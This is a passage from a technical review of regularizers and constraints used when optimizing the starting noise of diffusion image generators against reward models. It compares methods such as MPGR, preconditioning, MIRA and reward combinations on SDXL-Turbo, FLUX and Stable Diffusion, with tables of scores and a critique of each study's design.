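| No optimization | 5.44 | 25.0 | 0.292 | 0.82 | 22.5 |
| None | 7.98 | 19.7 | 0.209 | −0.95 | 18.6 |
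| KL | 6.59 | 22.2 | 0.255 | 0.27 | 19.9 |
| Norm | 6.63 | 21.8 | 0.250 | 0.19 | 19.8 |
| pix2pix-zero (autocorrelation) | 7.03 | 21.0 | 0.244 | 0.07 | 19.5 |
| ReNoise (autocorrelation) | 5.81 | 23.3 | 0.257 | 0.25 | 20.4 |
| MPGR | 5.86 | 25.0 | 0.277 | 0.73 | 21.4 |
| Entropy-based | 6.48 | 24.6 | 0.288 | 0.83 | 21.6 |

Without a regularizer, the target score rose by 2.5 points and every held-out score fell sharply. The norm regularizer prevented only part of this damage. At a learning rate of 5 and a weight of 0.1, ηλ is 0.5, so the regularizer corrects a small error in the noise's length in one step unless clipping limits the step. The length was therefore probably close to correct throughout, and most of the remaining damage must come from patterns in the noise.

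The comparison between the norm and entropy-based regularizers is the clearest result in the table. Their target scores differ by only 0.15, but ImageReward is 0.19 with one and 0.83 with the other. A small difference in how far the two searches went can't easily explain this gap.

MPGR is harder to judge, because the test probably gave it too much weight. Chang and colleagues scaled each penalty by a constant so that their gradients had the same average length on 140 test images. The constant is 1 for the norm regularizer, 125 for MPGR, 460 for the entropy-based penalty and 4,700 for KL. But a reward search starts from Gaussian noise, where the gradients have very different lengths.

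Near ordinary noise, the norm regularizer's gradient nearly vanishes. For a vector whose length is off by one standard deviation, it is 2 × 0.71 = 1.4, or 0.14 after weighting by 0.1. MPGR penalises absolute deviations, so its gradient hardly shrinks near the target. Its formula gives a gradient magnitude of about 25/√(2d), or 0.14, which becomes 1.7 when multiplied by 125 and 0.1. MPGR's weighted gradient is therefore about twelve times as large as the norm regularizer's. If the clip of 0.5 applies to the combined gradient, MPGR's contribution alone is more than three times the limit, and the reward has little influence on the update.

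The same test with shorter prompts, such as "A horse", supports this explanation. With MPGR, the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.99 to 5.74 for SDXL-Turbo's images and from 6.12 to 5.87 for SD-Turbo's. The search is supposed to maximise this score, so the drop means that the penalty was too strong. The comparison between MPGR and the entropy-based regularizer thus mostly reflects how Chang and colleagues set the weights, and they also had to reimplement MPGR. In a separate discussion of learning rates, they argue that a uniform rate misrepresents the different penalties and that each needs its own, but they don't follow this advice in the reward tests.

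The entropy-based regularizer also did poorly on SD-Turbo with the short prompts, raising the target by only 0.09 while ImageReward fell from 0.35 to −0.33.

### SDXL-Turbo: darkening a white animal

The second test minimises the average brightness of the image for 12 prompts such as "A photo of a white horse", again with four images each. The learning rate is 1 instead of 5.

| Regularizer | Brightness (target, lower is better) | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
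|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.504 | 28.0 | 0.306 | 1.18 | 23.2 |
| None | 0.021 | 18.6 | 0.110 | −2.28 | 17.6 |
| KL | 0.005 | 19.4 | 0.101 | −2.23 | 18.1 |
| Norm | 0.008 | 20.4 | 0.110 | −2.12 | 18.2 |
| pix2pix-zero (autocorrelation) | 0.070 | 23.0 | 0.178 | −1.58 | 19.0 |
| ReNoise (autocorrelation) | 0.108 | 27.1 | 0.240 | −0.10 | 20.8 |
| MPGR | 0.228 | 28.2 | 0.287 | 0.93 | 22.5 |
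| Entropy-based | 0.270 | 27.9 | 0.298 | 1.04 | 22.8 |

The KL and norm regularizers made the images even darker than the search without a regularizer did. An average brightness of 0.005 is nearly black, so keeping the noise at the right length did not stop the images from darkening.

Going down the table, the regularized images get brighter and their held-out scores generally improve. All six regularizers could lie on the same trade-off curve, with the entropy-based one stopping earliest. It has a slightly higher ImageReward than MPGR, but its images are brighter, so the table can't show which is better.

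The problem is more obvious on SD-Turbo. The entropy-based regularizer had the best HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore scores of all the optimized versions, but it reduced brightness only from 0.499 to 0.481. A method that left the noise unchanged would have done about as well on the held-out scores.

### FLUX: four methods at 200 steps

Hwang and Sung compared gradient preconditioning with the norm regularizer, DNO's penalty and MPGR on one-step FLUX. They report how far each method could raise Aesthetic Score without lowering PickScore, although PickScore fell slightly with DNO's penalty. The times are for a single A6000 GPU.

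| Method | Steps | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.83 | – |
| No regularizer | 200 | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.41 | – |
| Norm | 200 | 7.06 | 0.219 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 232.0 |
| DNO's penalty | 200 | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.70 | 255.4 |
| MPGR | 200 | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 235.5 |
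| Preconditioning | 60 | 7.12 | 0.220 | – | – | 69.7 |
| Preconditioning | 200 | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.85 | 232.2 |

Only preconditioning has a clear lead. It reaches MPGR's target score in 30% of the time MPGR takes, and after 200 steps its target score is almost two points higher and its held-out scores are slightly better.

The rows don't all use the same optimizer, however. The results for the norm regularizer, MPGR and no regularizer match the 200-step results that Hwang and colleagues published earlier, apart from small differences in the target. The HPSv2 and ImageReward values for the norm regularizer come from that earlier work. Those earlier runs used Nesterov momentum, whereas preconditioning used Adam, so some of its lead may come from the optimizer.

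### What the weight sweep adds

Hwang and Sung's sweep of penalty weights helps answer that question. Its result for DNO's penalty at a weight of 2 is identical to the one above and differs from the older Nesterov result, so the sweep presumably used Adam. Each cell gives the Aesthetic Score, then HPSv2.

| Weight | Norm | DNO's penalty | MPGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.19, 0.271 | 6.91, 0.261 | 7.10, 0.277 |
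| 1 | 7.19, 0.277 | 6.95, 0.276 | 6.99, 0.276 |
| 2 | 6.86, 0.270 | 7.02, 0.286 | 6.93, 0.287 |
| 4 | 7.23, 0.289 | 6.99, 0.298 | 7.05, 0.293 |

No combination comes close to 8.91, so neither the optimizer nor a poorly chosen weight is likely to account for the lead.

The sweep also shows that the weight of 2 in the main comparison was too low. All three penalties had their best HPSv2 and PickScore at 4, the largest weight tried, so larger weights might have done better still. The target score barely fell at that weight, and with DNO's penalty, both held-out scores were higher than before optimization.

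Surprisingly, the target hardly changes with the weight. If the sweep rescaled the gradients, raising the weight from 0.5 to 4 should have cut the reward's share of each step from 89% to 24%. Either the sweep used fixed weights or, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, the reward rises faster when the noise stays typical.

The learning rate may still explain part of preconditioning's lead. For the penalties, Hwang and Sung also tried a learning rate of 0.01, half the main one, but no higher rate. A higher rate might have helped, because the penalties were still improving after 200 steps. In the earlier runs, MPGR reached 8.44 after 500 steps and was still gaining 0.34 points per 100 steps. Preconditioning does better on the target, on ImageReward and on HPSv2 in less than half the time, which is stronger evidence for it than the comparison at 200 steps.

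### Why the penalties tie in one test and separate in the other

The three penalties score almost the same on FLUX because the table compares them at a fixed number of steps, and in 200 steps even the search without a regularizer reached only 7.01. The target score mainly reflects the step size and the number of steps. The order of the three penalties means little, since the norm regularizer's score varied by 0.37 in the weight sweep with no consistent trend.

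Without a regularizer, the search on SDXL-Turbo raised the target by 2.5 points instead of 1.0 and lowered ImageReward by 1.8 instead of 0.4. When the reward has such a strong effect, the result depends heavily on the strength of each penalty, but each penalty was tested at only one strength.

Comparing the methods at equal target scores avoids much of this problem. Hwang and colleagues published results for every 100 steps, so we can compare the searches using the reported step where each came closest to an Aesthetic Score of 7.8.

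| Regularizer | Steps | Aesthetic Score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 7.82 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| KL | 400 | 7.84 | 0.48 | 0.275 |
| DNO's penalty | 400 | 7.72 | 0.65 | 0.284 |
| Kurtosis | 400 | 7.77 | 0.73 | 0.291 |
| Norm | 400 | 7.86 | 0.75 | 0.291 |
| MPGR | 300 | 7.66 | 0.78 | 0.292 |

All the penalties help, and MPGR is slightly ahead while needing fewer steps. But the gap between KL and the norm regularizer is suspicious. Both control the length of the noise, and KL also controls its mean, so KL should do at least as well. On SDXL-Turbo the two were nearly identical. A difference of 0.27 in ImageReward between such similar penalties suggests that chance or implementation details can matter as much as the choice of regularizer. The FLUX and SDXL-Turbo tables don't give error margins.

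The researchers who ran each of these tests also developed the method that won. The results may still be right, but people usually know best how to set up their own method. No test has compared the two strongest methods from 2026 with each other. The SDXL-Turbo test leaves out preconditioning and DNO's penalty, and the FLUX test leaves out the entropy-based regularizer.

The held-out scores are also less varied than they look, because three of the four used on SDXL-Turbo build on CLIP. The exception, ImageReward, is therefore the most useful. Neither test included human judgments of the images.

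### Further checks on preconditioning

Hwang and Sung repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts, with PickScore as the target. Preconditioning raised PickScore from 0.227 to 0.266, while DNO's penalty and MPGR each raised it to 0.244. HPSv2 rose to 0.315 with preconditioning, compared with about 0.303 for the other two. Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62 with preconditioning and stayed within 0.02 of its starting value with MPGR and DNO's penalty. HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore, so its larger gain with preconditioning would be expected whether or not the images improved.

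On SANA-Sprint, another one-step model, preconditioning reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.16, while the three penalties again had similar scores, from 7.57 to 7.61. The held-out scores of all four methods were close to their starting values.

A similar test on SD-Turbo gave 8.57 for preconditioning and 7.52 to 7.58 for the penalties, but its starting images look faulty. Their average ImageReward was −2.28, far below the 0.35 and 0.67 that Chang and colleagues measured for ordinary SD-Turbo images of animals. Every method greatly raised the held-out scores, which suggests that part of the improvement came from fixing bad starting images.

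Hwang and Sung generated 1,125 images with and without preconditioning to check whether optimization makes the images more alike. Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently and assigns them to many classes. It was 21.1 with preconditioning and 22.3 for ordinary images from the same starting noise. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, rose from 6.4 to 7.0. Neither result suggests a loss of variety.

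The optimized images did differ from ordinary ones, with an FID of about 26.5 between the two, compared with 14.5 between two independent sets of ordinary images. FID measures only the size of a difference, so it would rise whether the images had improved, as Hwang and Sung interpret the shift, or become worse.

Gradient search is worth the compute only if it beats drawing more images and keeping the best one. On FLUX, every gradient method beat the best of 200 draws. Tang and colleagues found the same on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where three minutes of regularized search gave an Aesthetic Score of 7.20, compared with 6.53 for the best image from ten minutes of drawing.

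### Cost per step

The time spent computing the regularizer rarely matters. Chang and colleagues measured the first six rows below. The last two are calculated from Hwang and Sung's FLUX timings, which may have been run on different hardware.

| Method | Extra time per step |
|---|---|
| KL | 0.4 ms |
| Norm | 0.5 ms |
| MPGR | 0.7 ms |
| pix2pix-zero | 2.6 ms |
| ReNoise | 3.1 ms |
| Entropy-based | 15.0 ms |
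| Preconditioning | About 0.5 ms |
| DNO's penalty | About 120 ms |

A complete step, including the generator and the reward model, takes about 1.2 seconds on FLUX and 0.4 seconds on SDXL-Turbo. Only DNO's penalty takes a noticeable share of that time, about 10% on FLUX.

The entropy-based penalty probably takes less time in practice than the table indicates. In a second set of timings, Chang and colleagues measured 15.1 milliseconds for noise of 512×512 positions but only 6.0 for 64×64, the size that SDXL-Turbo uses. At 1024×1024 the penalty took 80 milliseconds and 889 megabytes of memory, so its time and memory use could become a problem for models that work directly on large images.

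Reducing the number of generator passes saves far more time. Tang and colleagues gave each search one minute and varied the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Aesthetic Score reached 5.75 with 50 steps and 6.77 with 20, because the shorter sampler left time for more updates. They kept the learning rate and penalty weight unchanged and reported only the target rewards. More updates also give the noise more chances to drift, so the checklist and held-out scores need to be checked again after the sampler is shortened.

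## Constraining the image when the noise looks typical

Every penalty and restriction described so far acts only on the noise vector. If the reward model overrates some images that a generator makes from typical noise, these methods do not stop the search from finding them.

A noise test can do little about such shortcuts. Suppose a test accepts 99.9% of true Gaussian draws, and one ordinary image in a hundred exploits a flaw in the reward. Even if every rejected draw produced a flawed image, the test would still accept nine tenths of the flawed ones. Much rarer shortcuts could in theory all fall among the rejected draws. But a test of averages, correlations and frequencies is unrelated to a reward model's mistakes, so it would probably accept most of them too.

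The remaining options are to constrain the image itself or to make the reward harder to exploit.

### The case against noise constraints

The method MIRA constrains the image. *MIRA* calls noise-space regularization "fundamentally insufficient" and shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce very different images for the same prompt. With a stochastic sampler, a single starting vector produces a distribution of images, and the paper also states a proposition that two vectors can be close in noise space without their image distributions being close.

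The proof replaces the generator with a chain of single numbers. Each of T steps multiplies the current value by θ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If two runs start at z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between their final distributions is

θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)²

The factor in front of the squared distance grows without limit as θ grows, so a small distance between the starting values guarantees nothing unless one knows θ.

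For any fixed θ, however, the divergence falls to zero as z₁ approaches z₂, so in this example a given generator does turn close starting values into close distributions. The proof also assumes that |θ| > 1, which makes the values grow at every step. In a chain that keeps them at a constant size, with θ² + σ² = 1, the fresh noise gradually removes the influence of the starting value. At θ = 0.95 and T = 50, the factor is only 0.003. Real generators are nonlinear and can be far more sensitive in places, as the example images suggest, but the proof doesn't show this.

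The proposition concerns the distance between the optimized vector and its starting point, whereas most regularizers, including the norm regularizer, DNO's penalty, MPGR and the entropy-based penalty, penalise departures from the statistics of Gaussian noise. Two independent draws at d = 16,384 are about √(2d) = 181 apart, more than the length of either, and they usually give quite different images, neither of which is a case of reward hacking. A large change in the image is therefore not evidence against a constraint on typicality. The proposition is more relevant to methods like InitNO, whose divergence term penalises distance from the original draw.

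The image can change a great deal while the noise stays within the typical set, so a search can stay there and still reach rare images that score well but match the prompt badly. Statistics of the noise can't measure this mismatch because they don't depend on the prompt.

### MIRA's penalty

Ideally, MIRA would penalise the KL divergence between the images from the current noise z and those from the starting noise z₀. Since this divergence is intractable for images, MIRA replaces it with

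Σ σₜ² (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

averaged over sampling paths. Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, and σₜ comes from the sampler's noise schedule. The vector s is the gradient of the log-density at xₜ, which researchers call the score. (It has nothing to do with the reward.) A diffusion model's noise estimate supplies it, up to a scaling factor.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw z₀, generate an image, and record S₀, the sum of σₜ²‖s‖² along the path.
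2. Generate an image from the current z and record the same sum, S.
3. Compute the loss −r + β(S₀ − S), where r is the reward, and move z against its gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 50 times in the experiments.

In most experiments, MIRA adjusts all the noise of a 100-step stochastic sampler with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01. The weight β ranges from 0.2 for Aesthetic Score to 1 for brightness.

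### Is the penalty an upper bound?

*MIRA* presents the penalty as an upper-bound surrogate for the KL divergence. The first step of the derivation is sound. An image is the end of a sampling path, so the divergence between two distributions of images can't exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions of whole paths.

The path divergence also has a simple exact form, which the derivation doesn't use. After the first step, each move depends only on the current noisy image and no longer on the starting vector. All later steps therefore cancel, which leaves

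‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²)

where μ is the mean of the first denoising step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added there. The first of 100 steps removes little noise, so μ(z) is roughly a slightly shrunken copy of z. The exact bound is thus close to a penalty on the squared distance between z and z₀, which is a noise-space constraint.

MIRA's approximation does not preserve the bound. The derivation evaluates both squared scores on the path that starts at z, but the algorithm computes S₀ on the original path and S on the current one. *MIRA* attributes small negative estimates to sampling variance, but unlike a KL divergence, the difference between these sums could be negative even with unlimited samples.

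A more practical problem is that nothing in the algorithm's update pulls the image back towards the original. S₀ is a fixed number, so its gradient with respect to z is zero. The search in effect maximises r + βS and would take the same steps whatever the value of S₀.

If σₜ is the total noise level of xₜ, each term of S is the squared length of the noise the network predicts at that step. The penalty then favours paths on which the network predicts more noise, and it is unclear why this should preserve the subject of the picture. The penalty may simply compete with the reward. Over 100 steps with 16,384 values each, S would be around 1.6 million, so a 0.1% change in S would move the weighted penalty by about 330 at β = 0.2, while Aesthetic Score changes by a few points at most. Unless the code averages over the values, the reward would have little influence on the search.

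The KL divergence that MIRA aims to approximate is also infinite in its main experiments whenever two noise vectors give different images. This is because the search controls all the noise, so each vector gives exactly one image. The divergence is infinite for a one-step generator for the same reason.

None of this proves that the method fails, but the evidence for it has to come from the images.

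### What MIRA achieves

The table gives average rewards on Stable Diffusion v1.5 for 45 animal prompts. DNO used its probability regularizer. For DNO and MIRA, the scores in each column come from optimizing that column's reward.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.04 | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.4 | −0.12 |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.4 | 0.11 |
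| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.6 | 0.95 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.2 | 0.81 |

On the three rewards that predict human judgements, five minutes of MIRA gains less than drawing 50 images and keeping the best one, which takes under two minutes. MIRA does stay much closer to the base model than DNO. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images in CLIP's representation, was 0.063 between MIRA's images and 900 ordinary images, and 0.281 for DNO's. A search that barely changes the image would also have a low CMMD, so this doesn't show that MIRA found better images. *MIRA* also plots its own KL estimate, which stays near zero for MIRA and grows for DNO, but MIRA's loss includes that estimate.

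In the human studies, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images overall. They saw pairs of images with a prompt and chose the one they would rather receive, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Generator | Optimized reward | Compared with | Preference for MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic Score | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

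The 80.30% is strong evidence that DNO's images at an Aesthetic Score of 9.04 are over-optimized, but weaker evidence for MIRA, because the volunteers never compared MIRA's images with ordinary ones. GPT-4o, a language model that can judge images, preferred MIRA's images to ordinary ones for 60% of the 45 prompts and DNO's for 42%. With so few prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4o's instructions were also to avoid vivid colours, strong sharpening and harsh light, which favours a method that changes the image little.

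Stopping DNO earlier might have helped just as much. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, DNO reached an Aesthetic Score of 5.75 after one minute, above MIRA's final 5.65. It would be useful to compare the two methods at the same reward, but *MIRA* doesn't. In its sweep of β, a higher weight lowers the reward and improves the match with the prompt, and the paper acknowledges that stopping early does the same.

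MIRA's results for brightness are more convincing. It achieved 87% of DNO's increase, and GPT-4o still preferred its images in 78% of comparisons. For darkness, the figures were 84% and 64%. These rewards openly conflict with the prompt, so keeping the subject visible is an achievement, even if the derivation doesn't explain it.

A further comparison gave MIRA and several methods that select among sampling paths the same running time. One of these methods, DAS, carries a group of partly denoised images through the sampler and repeatedly copies the promising ones, in order to sample from a reward-tilted distribution instead of maximising the reward. For Aesthetic Score, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DAS on only 17 of the 45 prompts. Against two other path-selection methods and the best of 50 draws, MIRA won on 24 to 26 prompts. Random choices would give MIRA 22.5 wins on average, with a standard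 deviation of 3.4, so none of these results is decisive, but they give no reason to prefer MIRA for aesthetics. For brightness and darkness, MIRA won at least 73% of the comparisons with each method. It needed 9 GB of memory, while DAS needed 24 GB.

A variant, MIRA-DPO, handles rewards that have no gradient, such as how small an image's JPEG file is. It generates two images, uses the reward only to decide which is better, and adjusts both noise vectors. Its loss falls when the KL estimate rises for the winner and falls for the loser, so it encourages estimated drift in the winning image instead of penalising it. In two published examples, the animals in MIRA-DPO's images remained recognisable while DNO's image became almost blank, but two examples are too few to judge the method.

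### Adding rewards together

If the flaw lies in the reward, optimizing several rewards at once can help. An image that exploits one model's mistake then raises the combined reward only if it doesn't lower the other models' scores by more. The optimizer can still exploit flaws that the models share.

ReNO's sum weights ImageReward by 1, HPSv2 by 5, PickScore by 0.05 and CLIP score by 1. These weights mostly compensate for the rewards' different scales. When every reward is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, ImageReward has four times the weight of HPSv2 or CLIP score, and eight times the weight of PickScore.

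Eyring and colleagues tested every combination of the four on SD-Turbo. The table shows some of these combinations with their scores on the T2I-CompBench colour test and Aesthetic Score, neither of which the search optimized.

| Optimized reward | Colour | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.61 |
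| PickScore and ImageReward | 0.780 | 5.66 |
| All four | 0.783 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone produces most of the colour gain but slightly lowers Aesthetic Score. Adding the other three rewards prevents that decline and improves colour by only 0.011. The colour test may overstate ImageReward's benefit, because both build on BLIP. The table is better evidence that combining rewards protects against side effects than that it raises scores.

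A second test comes closer to measuring reward hacking. Eyring and colleagues left out one reward at a time, optimized the other three and checked the missing one. The most informative case is ImageReward, because the other three all build on CLIP. Its score rose from 0.55 to 1.24 on SD-Turbo, improving for 90% of the images, and from 0.92 to 1.27 on SDXL-Turbo, improving for 81%. If the search had mainly exploited flaws in CLIP, ImageReward, which has a different backbone, would be unlikely to improve for so many images. A search longer than ReNO's 50 steps could do worse on this test.

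When rewards are simply added together, one of them can still determine almost all of the update. Kasaei and colleagues measured the gradients of four rewards in CARINOX, including VQA Score, which uses a model that answers questions about the picture. At the first step, the average gradient length was 39 for VQA Score and 2.4 for the Human Preference Score. At the last step, the lengths were 4.0 and 0.22. CARINOX therefore clips each gradient separately, to a length of 0.01. Without the clipping, its example images had the right objects and colours, but the animals looked waxy and the fruit unnatural.

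The choice of rewards also matters. Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, in eight categories such as colour, shape and number of objects. ImageReward's rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.73 across the categories, while Aesthetic Score's never exceeded 0.20. The low correlation is unsurprising, because Aesthetic Score is computed without the prompt, but it makes the score risky to optimize alone. When Eyring and colleagues optimized it, the score rose but the images did not always look better. Even a high correlation does not guarantee that a score is safe to optimize, because the rated images had not been optimized for these scores, and optimization favours images whose scores are too high.

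Optimizing each of CARINOX's four rewards alone on SD-Turbo gave average T2I-CompBench scores between 0.47 and 0.53, compared with 0.55 for all four together. Human raters scored how well images matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, giving ordinary SD-Turbo images 0.46, ReNO's 0.62 and CARINOX's 0.75. However, FID from real photographs worsened from 8.1 for SD-Turbo to 10.1 for ReNO and 12.9 for CARINOX. The increase of about 60% from SD-Turbo to CARINOX shows that better agreement with the prompt can still come with less natural images, although Kasaei and colleagues call the loss of quality minimal.

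### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Evidence from fine-tuning raises a doubt about all penalties that keep a generator near its original behaviour. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion models by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a model only for passing GenEval's test for the right objects, it learned to draw the objects and leave out the background. A KL penalty towards the original model slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking when they reached similar rewards. Liang and colleagues describe this comparison but give no measurements.

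A possible explanation is that a KL penalty doesn't change the mix of images at each reward level. The distribution that best balances reward against KL divergence is the reward-tilted distribution, here over images instead of noise vectors, with λ as the weight of the penalty. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all images with the same reward by the same factor, so λ changes only how common each reward level is. If nine in ten of the original model's images at some reward level are shortcuts, nine in ten will still be shortcuts after tilting, for any λ.

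The same reasoning applies to reward shortcuts in noise optimization. A tighter constraint on the noise may keep the search from reaching the reward level where shortcuts dominate, but it can't improve the images at that level.

It doesn't carry over to out-of-distribution hacking. In the FLUX searches by Hwang and colleagues, ImageReward was much higher with MPGR than without it at the same Aesthetic Score, so the penalty did more than delay the damage. Constraining the noise can exclude images that require atypical noise, but the plain backgrounds and recurring styles in the fine-tuning experiments may have been within the original model's normal range.

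Combining rewards helped in fine-tuning too, with similar limits. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference reward to GenEval, the model kept the required objects and produced richer scenes. Reward hacking appeared later and was less severe, but it could still dominate after long enough training, so they continue to recommend stopping early. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, training on three rewards together gave a lower GenEval score than training on GenEval alone (0.924 versus 0.976).

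Before tightening a noise constraint, it helps to check whether ordinary noise can produce images that exploit shortcuts in the reward. One way is to generate a few hundred images for a typical prompt without optimization and look at the highest-scoring ones. If they look worse than average images, the reward needs changing. If they look good but the optimized images don't, drift is a more likely cause, and the checklist for the noise vector can help confirm it. This check reliably finds only common shortcuts. A sample of 200 images has an 87% chance of including an example of a shortcut that affects one image in a hundred, but only a 2% chance for one that affects one in ten thousand.
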